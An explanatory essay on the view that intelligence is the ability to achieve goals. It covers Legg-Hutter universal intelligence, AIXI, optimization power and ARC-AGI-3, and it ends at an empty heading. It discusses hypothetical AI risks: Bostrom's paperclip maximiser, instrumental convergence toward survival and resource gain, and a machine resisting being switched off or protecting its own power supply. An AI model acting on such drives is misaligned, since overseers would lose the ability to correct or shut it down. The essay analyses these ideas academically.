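# Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and what that account does in arguments about AI risk

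## What is the instrumental account of intelligence, and where does it come from?

The instrumental account of intelligence is the view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. AI researchers have used some version of it since the early years of the field, and several of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI base their arguments on it. Under this definition, a machine need not be conscious to be intelligent, and it could in principle count as brilliant while pursuing a pointless or horrible goal.

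In AI, an *agent* usually means an entity that perceives and acts. The chess program Stockfish, which plays better than any human, is an agent because it takes in the position on a board and puts out a move. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, applies the word to thermostats and nations as well as to people and robots. Checkmate is Stockfish's *final goal*, what it pursues for its own sake. Capturing the opponent's queen is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only when that makes checkmate more likely. It will sacrifice its own queen for the same reason. For programs that learn by trial and error, designers define success with a *reward function*, a rule that scores the agent's behaviour, for instance one point for a win and none for a loss. Calling checkmate Stockfish's goal means that its moves tend towards checkmate whatever the opponent does, and doesn't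 assume that the program cares about winning.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives a stranger example, which is central to most of this debate. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can ever affect. He also imagines one that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that calculates digits of pi forever. To make paperclips, the first AI might have to learn metallurgy, finance and how to handle people. If it did these things superbly, it would be superbly intelligent on the instrumental account, however silly its goal.

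### The main wordings

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave the account a form that is close to standard: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this among the definitions closest to a consensus. Legg and Hutter, both AI theorists, derived it from features shared by ten definitions of human intelligence from psychologists, including Alfred Binet, David Wechsler and Robert Sternberg. The psychologists describe an individual dealing with an environment. They connect intelligence with success, which implies a goal, though they leave open which goal. They also stress learning and adaptation, which the individual would not need if it already knew the environment completely.

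The derivation is less neutral than it looks. Legg and Hutter introduce the ten definitions as sharing a similar perspective, so it is unsurprising that they have a common core. Some of the ten also include elements that the resulting definition omits. The American Psychological Association mentions the ability to understand complex ideas, and Binet's definition is about judgement and good sense. Legg and Hutter respond to this objection when they discuss another definition, signed by 52 experts, which lists capacities such as reasoning, planning and abstract thinking. They reply that these capacities help an agent to achieve its goals, and that intelligence is the *effect* of such capacities, whichever ones the agent has, so an agent that did equally well by quite different means would be equally intelligent.

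In *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book for general readers, Russell says more loosely that an entity is more intelligent the more likely its actions are to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. He applies this even to the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which swims for longer when it senses rising glucose and tumbles when it senses less. This behavior is likely to get it glucose, so it has some intelligence, but only a little, because it never learns. If every promising trail of glucose led to a spot of poison, the bacterium would keep following the trails.

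Bostrom describes intelligence in terms of skills, whereas Russell describes it in terms of results. By "intelligence" Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone, give a similar account. On a companion page to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they write that an intelligence is "anything that does the work of intelligence", and they divide that work into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome.

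The split between prediction and steering matters for the later arguments because only prediction has a common standard. All predictions can be checked against the same reality. We can score forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and two forecasters with the same information will tend to agree more as they improve. We can't score steering until someone specifies the agent's goal. According to the companion page, steering does not converge as accuracy does, since generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled.

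The term "instrumental intelligence" comes from the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), who are critical of how others use this account of intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they apply the term to the accounts of Bostrom, Russell, and Legg and Hutter, and use it to mean intelligence in the service of given goals.

### Where the idea comes from

Russell traces the instrumental account to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate "not about ends, but about means". A doctor, for example, takes healing as the end and asks what would achieve it most easily and best, then what would achieve that, and works backwards until he reaches something he can do now. In the eighteenth century, David Hume went further and argued that reason cannot supply ends at all. In Bostrom's summary of Hume, beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, even beliefs about what it would be good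 to do, unless the person already has some desire. Bostrom draws on Hume for support but denies that his own argument depends on Hume being right.

Neither philosopher gave a way to choose when the means might fail, and the mathematics for that grew out of gambling. Suppose one bet offers a 20 percent chance of $10 and another a 5 percent chance of $100. Their expected values, the average winnings over many plays, are $2 and $5, so the second bet is better. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli noticed that the rule breaks down for large sums. Most people would take a certain $10,000,000 over a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100, although the gamble has the higher expected value by a dollar. Bernoulli concluded that people weigh *utility*, an inner measure of how much an outcome is worth to them, which grows more slowly than money does. The expected utility of an act $a$ is then

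$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

In the mid-twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea an axiomatic basis. They proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions, the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers sausage pizza to plain, and plain to pineapple, also prefers sausage to pineapple. The conditions restrict the pattern of the preferences but not their content. Russell points out that a life of self-denial, spent wholly on reducing other people's suffering, is perfectly rational by this standard. A life spent on making paperclips is also rational by this standard. Hume's separation of reason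 from desire reappears here as the distinction between the probabilities $P$, which evidence can correct, and the utility function $U$, which the theory takes as given.

The theorem concerns consistent choice among options whose odds are already known, so it is not by itself a measure of intelligence. In practice, most of the difficulty lies in finding the options and working out the odds. Russell again uses chess as an example. People fail to play the best moves because the problem is too complex for them, even though their preferences about winning are consistent. The instrumental account adds a scale of competence to decision theory. An agent is more intelligent the closer it comes, over a range of problems, to what an ideal maximiser would do.

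AI researchers adopted this idea when they needed a foundation for their subject. According to Russell, some of the early work in the 1940s and 1950s tried to emulate human thinking, but the field settled on rationality, which counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Designers specify the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the "standard model", and he finds the same approach in control theory, where engineers minimise a cost function, and in statistics and economics. His textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), taught AI as the design of rational agents, and more than 1,300 universities have used it. Russell now thinks the standard model is a mistake, because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. He objects to the consequences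 of building machines that are intelligent in this sense, but does not deny that it is a sense of "intelligence".

### Why leave so much out?

Legg and Hutter wanted to compare the intelligence of humans, dogs, flies, robots and chat programs. IQ scores don't help because they only rank people against other people. The abilities that seem cleverest in humans are also an unreliable starting point, since feats of memory and arithmetic once looked like hallmarks of intelligence but are trivial for a computer. So they asked for a definition that does not depend on any particular senses, hardware or goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the word "intelligence" to the word "engine". A rocket motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because of what they do.

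The instrumental account leaves out consciousness for a different reason. Russell asks the reader to suppose that someone has analysed a program and found that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change the prediction, since the prediction rests on the code. For Russell, what matters is "competence, not consciousness". Likewise, in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Müller and Cannon quote, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest, and he leaves open whether it would have any subjective experience. Legg and Hutter also object that definitions that appeal to consciousness or imagination only move the problem to another word that nobody has defined.

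Leaving out values is the most contentious of these choices, and Bostrom defends it with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and claims only that the man need not be *unintelligent*, since he may forecast and plan as well as anyone. Bostrom is interested in what different kinds of system would do, so he uses "intelligence" for the capacity that makes them effective and separates it from "thicker" notions of rationality that require good ends.

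These are reasons for choosing a concept, but they do not show that intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals. These writers mostly admit this. Bostrom qualifies his definition with the phrase "for our purposes". In an earlier short paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter expect some researchers to object to their definition, and reply that it captures what they hope to achieve in machines. Yudkowsky and Soares are happy for others to define the word differently elsewhere. Choosing a definition this way is reasonable as long as the author keeps to it throughout the argument.

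### Whose goals?

The wordings also disagree with one another on a point that is easy to miss. Russell speaks of what an entity wants, and of machines achieving *their* objectives. On this reading intelligence is success at the agent's own goals. Legg and Hutter could not use that, because an agent with one built-in goal would be fit for only one kind of test. They borrow a method from animal training, where the trainer cannot explain the task and rewards the right behaviour instead. Their agent receives a reward signal from its environment and tries to collect as much reward as it can. In a narrow sense its goal never changes. But the environment determines what earns the reward, so a tester can make it winning a game today and solving a puzzle tomorrow, and intelligence becomes success at whatever goal the tester sets. (How to turn this into a number is a separate problem, and Legg and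 Hutter have a formula for it.)

How intelligent the paperclip maximiser is depends on which of these readings we use. Judged by its own goal, it may be the most intelligent thing on Earth. Given a long series of games and puzzles, it may do nothing, because scoring points doesn't itself make paperclips, unless it works out that a good score will lead to more paperclips later. One could say that it *would* do well if it had the tester's goals, and Bostrom seems to have something like this in mind when he writes that intelligent search for plans can serve any goal. That makes intelligence a skill that transfers between goals, rather than just success at one of them.

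The own-goals reading also has trouble with goals that are too easy to achieve. An agent that wants only to stay where it is can succeed completely by lying still, but nobody would call it highly intelligent. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's variant, quoted in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), addresses this by requiring "complex goals in complex environments". The ambiguity matters little for Russell, because he holds that machines have no objectives of their own and pursue the ones people give them. It starts to matter if a machine ends up with a goal its designers didn't intend.

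### The two theses

Bostrom uses the instrumental account to state two claims about artificial agents. The *orthogonality thesis* is that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He allows a few exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent one that urgently wants to become stupid. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different final goals would still share some instrumental goals, such as survival and gaining resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal. The paperclip machine would have a reason to stay switched on even if it did not value its own existence. Bostrom credits the idea behind this second thesis to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems.

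The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom notes that it also doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy, even for someone who knew how to build one.

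## How can the ability to achieve goals be measured?

The orthogonality thesis refers to levels of intelligence, so it assumes that some agents are more intelligent than others. Legg and Hutter proposed a formula that would give every possible agent a score between 0 and 1. Nobody can compute these scores exactly, but calculations in small cases show how much the scores depend on choices that the verbal definition leaves open.

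### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and only a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will eventually notice and change its guess.

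The letter $\pi$ stands for the agent and $\mu$ for the environment. An agent here is just a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history of play. It could be a computer program or a person pressing buttons. The agent's *universal intelligence* is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu).$$

The measure multiplies how well the agent does in each environment in the set $E$ by a weight, then adds up the results.

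$V(\pi,\mu)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Adding up rewards raises a problem about time. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round from the start, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, averages 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 rounds they are 900 and 936. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then the ranking would depend on the rate. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. $V$ therefore lies between 0 and 1, and each environment fixes for itself how much speed matters. (To qualify, the coin game would have to pay out in shrinking amounts.)

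The set $E$ contains every environment that meets this condition and that a computer could simulate, including those with chance events. Chess is in the set, and the actual world might be too, since Legg and Hutter know of no physical law that a computer could not simulate.

$K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. A long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The environments can't all have equal weight because $E$ is infinite.

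Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Almost everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but anyone who answered 58 would lose marks in an IQ test. Legg and Hutter also imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player wins a note only by saying yes, so by the thirteenth note a sensible player says yes every time. Unknown to the player, the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player who failed to spot the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count the sensible player as more intelligent, because that player chose the action most likely to succeed given what they knew. The weights are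 meant to favour the sensible player on average, since a game in which the pattern continues has a shorter program than one with a trap at round thirteen.

Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment could have a very intricate structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The formula gives low scores to systems that are good at only one thing. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, does very well in one environment with a small weight and fails in almost all others. A very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward in the past would outscore it. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how high humans would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

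### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and from which he and Legg derived the formula, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every environment in $E$ as one it might be in, and gives each an initial probability of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each round it shifts probability towards the environments that predicted what it saw. It then considers every future that could follow from each available action and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. This is expected utility maximisation, with probabilities from Occam's razor and utilities from the reward signal.

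No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out $K$ in every case, and even if one could, searching through possible futures would be infeasible. AIXI is an ideal that real systems might approximate. Υ cannot be computed exactly either, so Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs, using them as environments and weighting the agent's results. Legg and Veness (2011) took up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, noting that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

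### Simple according to which machine?

A small example illustrates a deeper difficulty. Suppose there are only three environments: a guessing game with a complexity of 2 bits, a maze with 3 and a workshop with 5. (Real programs would be much longer.) Agent A is very good at the guessing game and poor at the other two. Agent B is mediocre at the guessing game and good at the other two.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | A's score | B's score |
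|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Workshop | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.256** | **0.253** |

A's total is 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.006, which puts A slightly ahead. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for drawing mazes, the maze might take 2 bits and the guessing game 3, which swaps their complexities. A's total then falls to 0.169 and B's rises to 0.291, so B is now much more intelligent than A by this measure, even though neither agent has changed.

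Legg and Hutter measure complexity relative to a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that serves as the description language. They acknowledge that a different machine can change the ranking of agents. The choice matters little for Kolmogorov complexity itself, because any such machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to every complexity. Legg and Hutter expected that the choice among simple machines would also make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

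In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how badly things can go with an unlucky choice of reference machine. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They design the reference machine so that one peculiar environment has a very short program and therefore gets most of the weight. In that environment everything looks normal as long as the agent keeps to the policy. At the first deviation the agent goes to "hell", where the reward is zero forever.

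An AIXI built on this machine will keep to the policy. Suppose it starts out 100 times more confident in the peculiar environment than in the ordinary mixture of environments. Deviating would earn nothing in the peculiar environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI will therefore obey as long as it expects obedience to earn more than 0.01. It will also never discover that deviating would go unpunished, because while it obeys, the peculiar environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, and its relative confidence in them doesn't change. Given a policy that correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence, AIXI would copy it and do worse than someone guessing at random.

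Pure prediction doesn't have this problem, because a forecaster who starts with odd assumptions sees each mistake and makes only a limited number of them. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter conclude that an AIXI that uses one reference machine can have almost the lowest possible Υ score when measured with another. They also conclude that for any policy a computer could follow, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. They call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective" and AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

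These results depend on rigged machines, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One idea is to require short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but the standard machine still has to be chosen. The requirement might not exclude many machines either, because the dogmatic machine above needs at most seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Markus Müller (not the Müller of Müller and Cannon) looked for a probability distribution over machines that would settle the question mathematically, and found that the distribution he wanted does not exist.

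Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well in every environment as another agent that behaves differently. If two agents ever act differently, then for either one there is an environment that reproduces the history up to that point and then gives that agent full reward forever and the other nothing. Any overall ranking therefore needs weights that reflect a judgement about which environments matter more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights. Arguments about AI risk can avoid some of this trouble, because they concern environments like the actual world and not every environment that a computer could simulate.

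### An agent with its own goal

Another agent in the example ignores the reward signal and makes only paperclips. It earns nothing in the guessing game or the maze, but it earns the full reward of 1 in the workshop because the reward there happens to be for paperclips. Its total is 0.031, about an eighth of what A and B score.

Yet this agent may be serving its own goal perfectly. Suppose all three environments contain some wire, and the agent turns it into as many paperclips as possible. If we replaced the reward with the number of paperclips, as a share of the maximum possible, the same behaviour would score 1 in every environment, for a total of 0.406, the most these weights allow. So an agent's Υ can be very different from its success at its own final goal.

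Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is easy to confuse with Russell's. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström defends the argument for existential risk from AI against Müller and Cannon. Like them, he cites the two definitions side by side as statements of instrumental intelligence. But Legg and Hutter's Υ measures success at an agent's own goal only if that goal is to collect reward.

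AIXI is such an agent. It would learn to make paperclips in the workshop and to find its way through the maze, but only because doing so earns reward in those environments. The same planning method could maximise something other than reward, which bears on the orthogonality thesis, but the resulting agent would no longer be guaranteed a high Υ.

Legg and Hutter recognise that putting the reward in the environment is a simplification. They point out that in humans, the judgement that touching something hot is bad happens inside the person. But if an agent had complete control over its own rewards, the perfect agent could award itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that looks at the state of the environment and issues the rewards. If that system used the paperclip agent's own goal, the agent would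 get the high score it got when we counted paperclips.

The difference matters when people use Υ to argue about danger. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) says that the Legg-Hutter definition "measures what matters for control". It argues that if two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with the much higher score will typically get its way. The paperclip agent is an awkward case for this claim because it scores far below A and B but might still beat both in a contest over wire.

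The claim is more plausible as a claim about skill. An agent that can master almost any task someone sets it could probably pursue a goal of its own just as well. But this assumes that skill at assigned goals transfers to the agent's own goal, which the formula doesn't guarantee. A high Υ is therefore decent evidence that an agent could be hard to control, but a low Υ is much weaker evidence that it would be easy to control, since the agent may have had no interest in the test.

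### Optimization power

Another way to measure success starts from the agent's own preferences. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent would prefer them, and then counts those that rank at least as high as the outcome that actually occurred. The smaller their share of the total, the more impressive the result. To turn the share into a convenient number, he takes a logarithm:

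$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number ranked at least as high as the actual one}}.$$

The score is in bits. An outcome that only just makes the top half scores 1 bit, and one that only just makes the top 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is $2^{10}$. Suppose each of the three environments has 1,024 possible outcomes and the paperclip agent always reaches the one with the most paperclips. It then scores 10 bits in each environment, whether or not anyone rewards it.

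This measure also gives little credit for goals that are too easy, such as staying put. If nine out of ten possible outcomes would leave the agent where it is, staying put earns about 0.15 bits. An agent scores high only if it succeeds by its own standards and that success was improbable.

How improbable an outcome is depends on the probability distribution used. Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, makes the choice explicit by using a default distribution, such as our beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing. Choosing this distribution is a little like choosing a reference machine, but it is often easier because we can sometimes observe what happens when the agent isn't there.

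We also need to know what the agent wants. If 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence, we could credit an invisible mind with wanting exactly that sequence, and with 30 bits of power to get it. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should assume a goal only if describing what the mind wants and how powerful it is shortens our account of events, or helps predict new ones, by more than the length of that description. Describing a preference for one exact sequence of 30 tosses takes about as long as recording the tosses, so it doesn't shorten the account. A coin that always lands heads doesn't justify assuming a goal either, because "it always lands heads" is shorter than a description of what the coin wants.

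Readers of the post raised two objections that Yudkowsky partly accepted. One wrote that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another wrote that reaching the highest point seems harder in a landscape with many hills than in one with a single hill, but the number of bits is the same if the landscapes are the same size and their summits equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits of optimization in an arbitrary domain, and that the measure was not supposed to capture how hard a search is. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires an agent to succeed in many areas without wasting resources, but the formula includes neither condition.

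### Skill or the speed of acquiring it?

A third reader complained that the formula leaves out the number of attempts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet bases his whole account on this kind of efficiency. He argues against measuring skill alone, because designers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of practice. Its performance then reveals little about how it would cope with something new. He proposes measuring *skill-acquisition efficiency* instead. Roughly, a system is more intelligent the more skill it acquires across a range of unfamiliar tasks, relative to the knowledge it began with and the experience it needed. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is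 more intelligent by this measure.

Legg and Hutter had already considered and rejected making efficiency part of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call it *more* intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. They also accepted that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would be intelligent if it performed well enough. But their example concerns computing resources, while Chollet is mainly concerned with knowledge and experience. Their positions on experience are closer than they seem, because a slow learner loses reward while it learns and so scores lower on Υ. A system like Deep Blue, whose knowledge is useful for only one game, also scores low. They mainly disagree about a system with built-in knowledge of an enormous range of environments. It would score highly on Υ, but Chollet would want to know how much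 of its success came from its designers.

To test his idea, Chollet created ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the aim as well as the rules. The accompanying paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) explains that the human baseline for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players. To score a level, the human's number of actions is divided by the AI's and the result is squared. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore gets 1 percent instead of 10 percent. Finishing faster than the human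 earns no bonus.

When the test came out, people could solve all 135 games and no leading AI model reached 1 percent. The Decoder reports a result that illustrates Chollet's distinction. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent with instructions that people had written by hand for a game they knew, but 0 on an unfamiliar game.

That gap has since narrowed quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. In *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on December's competition results, Faisal (2026) gives 72.56 percent as the winning score in the ARC-AGI-3 contest. He also reports that a newer OpenAI model reached 100 percent, though only with a special set-up. The best entry on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, he writes, scored 91.25 percent, up from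 24.03 percent a year earlier.

Before this rise in scores, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026). By his standard, AI systems have become considerably more intelligent in less than a year, and critics can no longer cite low ARC scores as proof that these systems have skill without intelligence.

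There are two reasons for caution. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may be too narrow, so that the tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. A model may already be familiar with the type of game even when each game is new to it. The second reason is that ARC-AGI-3 counts actions in the game but not the computation between them, so a model is not penalized for using a great deal of computation before each move. Astra's run cost $26,000. In a survey of earlier results, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Legg and Hutter meant their example of the rat to settle whether needing more computation makes a system less intelligent, but Chollet's definition does not commit him to their answer.

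*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. Chollet's proposal also leaves the choice of goals to the test's designers. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover what counts as winning, which the designers decided beforehand.

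## Which accounts hold that intelligence is more than achieving goals?

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure, but both approaches score a system on tasks that someone else has set. Other writers think any such account leaves something out. Some philosophers of mind say it leaves out understanding, and some moral philosophers say it leaves out the ability to judge ends. Many psychologists describe intelligence as a set of abilities, and some theorists tie it to staying alive. Some AI researchers make understanding the core of intelligence and treat goals as optional. Most of these accounts are compatible with the orthogonality thesis, including some that people use to argue against AI risk.

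### Understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shape, copies out the reply the rulebook gives and passes it back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by their shape, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, however good the output is.

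The philosopher John Haugeland had complained a year earlier that computers don't give a damn. He thought that people make sense of even ordinary stories partly because they care about their own lives and what sort of people they are, and a computer has nothing like that at stake. Brian Cantwell Smith built on this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which separates *reckoning* from *judgment*. Reckoning is calculation, which computers already do extraordinarily well. Judgment requires someone who cares whether their picture of the world is true and takes responsibility for acting on it. Suppose a program sorts hospital records that include a patient who exists only because of a typing error. The program will process that patient like any other unless something in the records reveals the error, whereas a doctor knows that the records are supposed to be about people.

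Pope Leo XIV takes a similar position in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. In a passage quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!*, he writes that AI systems "do not understand what they produce", because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom.

The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The instrumentalist doesn't have to settle this dispute, because if the answers are as good as a native speaker's, the room could write letters that persuade a banker in Shanghai to transfer money, whether or not the man or the room understands them.

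Some people who deny that present AI systems are conscious accept this separation. The post in The Intrinsic Perspective criticises the Pope for denying machines intelligence as well as consciousness. It argues that nobody can simply decree that a system understands nothing when it can discuss most subjects at length. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, writes that a brilliant superintelligence "could be experientially empty".

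Even if machines lack understanding, that doesn't limit what goals they could have. If anything, a powerful reckoner without judgment is more worrying, because nothing would make it stop to consider whether its goal was good. These views count against the argument for AI risk only if we add that a system without understanding will eventually fail at the tasks that would make it dangerous.

### Does a chess engine want to win?

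That extra claim is at issue in a dispute about whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that the answer depends on how the reader defines the word. An essay in the online magazine The Hinternet treats this answer as a retreat. It says the more fervid writers on AI once predicted that machines would develop malign intentions, and now insist that it doesn't matter whether they do. The essay argues that it matters for prediction whether an AI becomes conscious and whether it wants anything, and that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument makes sense only if the machines do become conscious.

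A historical case supports Yudkowsky and Soares. On the companion page *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they recall that in 1989 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov said no machine would ever beat him, because intelligence includes intuition and imagination. In 1996, in his first game against Deep Blue, the computer gave up a pawn in a way that damaged his position over the long term. Kasparov called it "a wonderful and extremely human move" and was stunned, because he thought a computer could not see such distant consequences. Deep Blue had only a crude method of judging any single position, but it searched so far ahead that the long-term consequences affected its choice of moves. It beat him in a match the following year without any passion for chess, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, whereas a human player who suddenly lost that passion would be crippled.

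This is good evidence that a machine without feelings can do something that people need feelings to do. But the evidence comes from a game with a small, complete set of rules, and the essay is about machines acting in the wider world.

In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe wanting by its effects and arrange examples of "wantlike" behaviour by degree. A rock rolling down a hill will get stuck in the first ravine. If an object kept changing course to avoid the ravines and reach the bottom, we would start to say it wanted to be lower down. A thermostat keeps a house at the right temperature in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever.

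The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre found an intermediate case in Sphex wasps. A wasp would drag a cricket to her burrow, leave it at the entrance and go in to check the burrow. If Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside, she dragged it back and checked again, and he reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. The second wasp looks more purposeful because she could get around an obstacle that the first could not. This way of ranking behaviour doesn't depend on what a wasp feels.

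Stockfish is an odd case by this standard, because it can overcome almost any obstacle on the board but does nothing if someone knocks the board over or unplugs the computer. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a forum post that defends the behavioural view, accepts that chess play shows only "a certain type of want-like behavior", and argues that AI systems will show more of it as they get better at long tasks.

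The Hinternet essay is therefore right that wanting matters for prediction. A person who badly wants to win will object when someone takes the board away, and Stockfish won't. But we can explain this difference by how much of the world each takes into account when choosing what to do. A chess program that included its own power supply in its plans, and acted to protect it, would be a very different opponent even if it felt nothing. Defending the essay's charge would require showing that only a conscious system could plan across the wider world in that way. Deep Blue doesn't rule out that possibility, but Kasparov had a similar intuition about chess and was wrong.

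### Reason that judges ends

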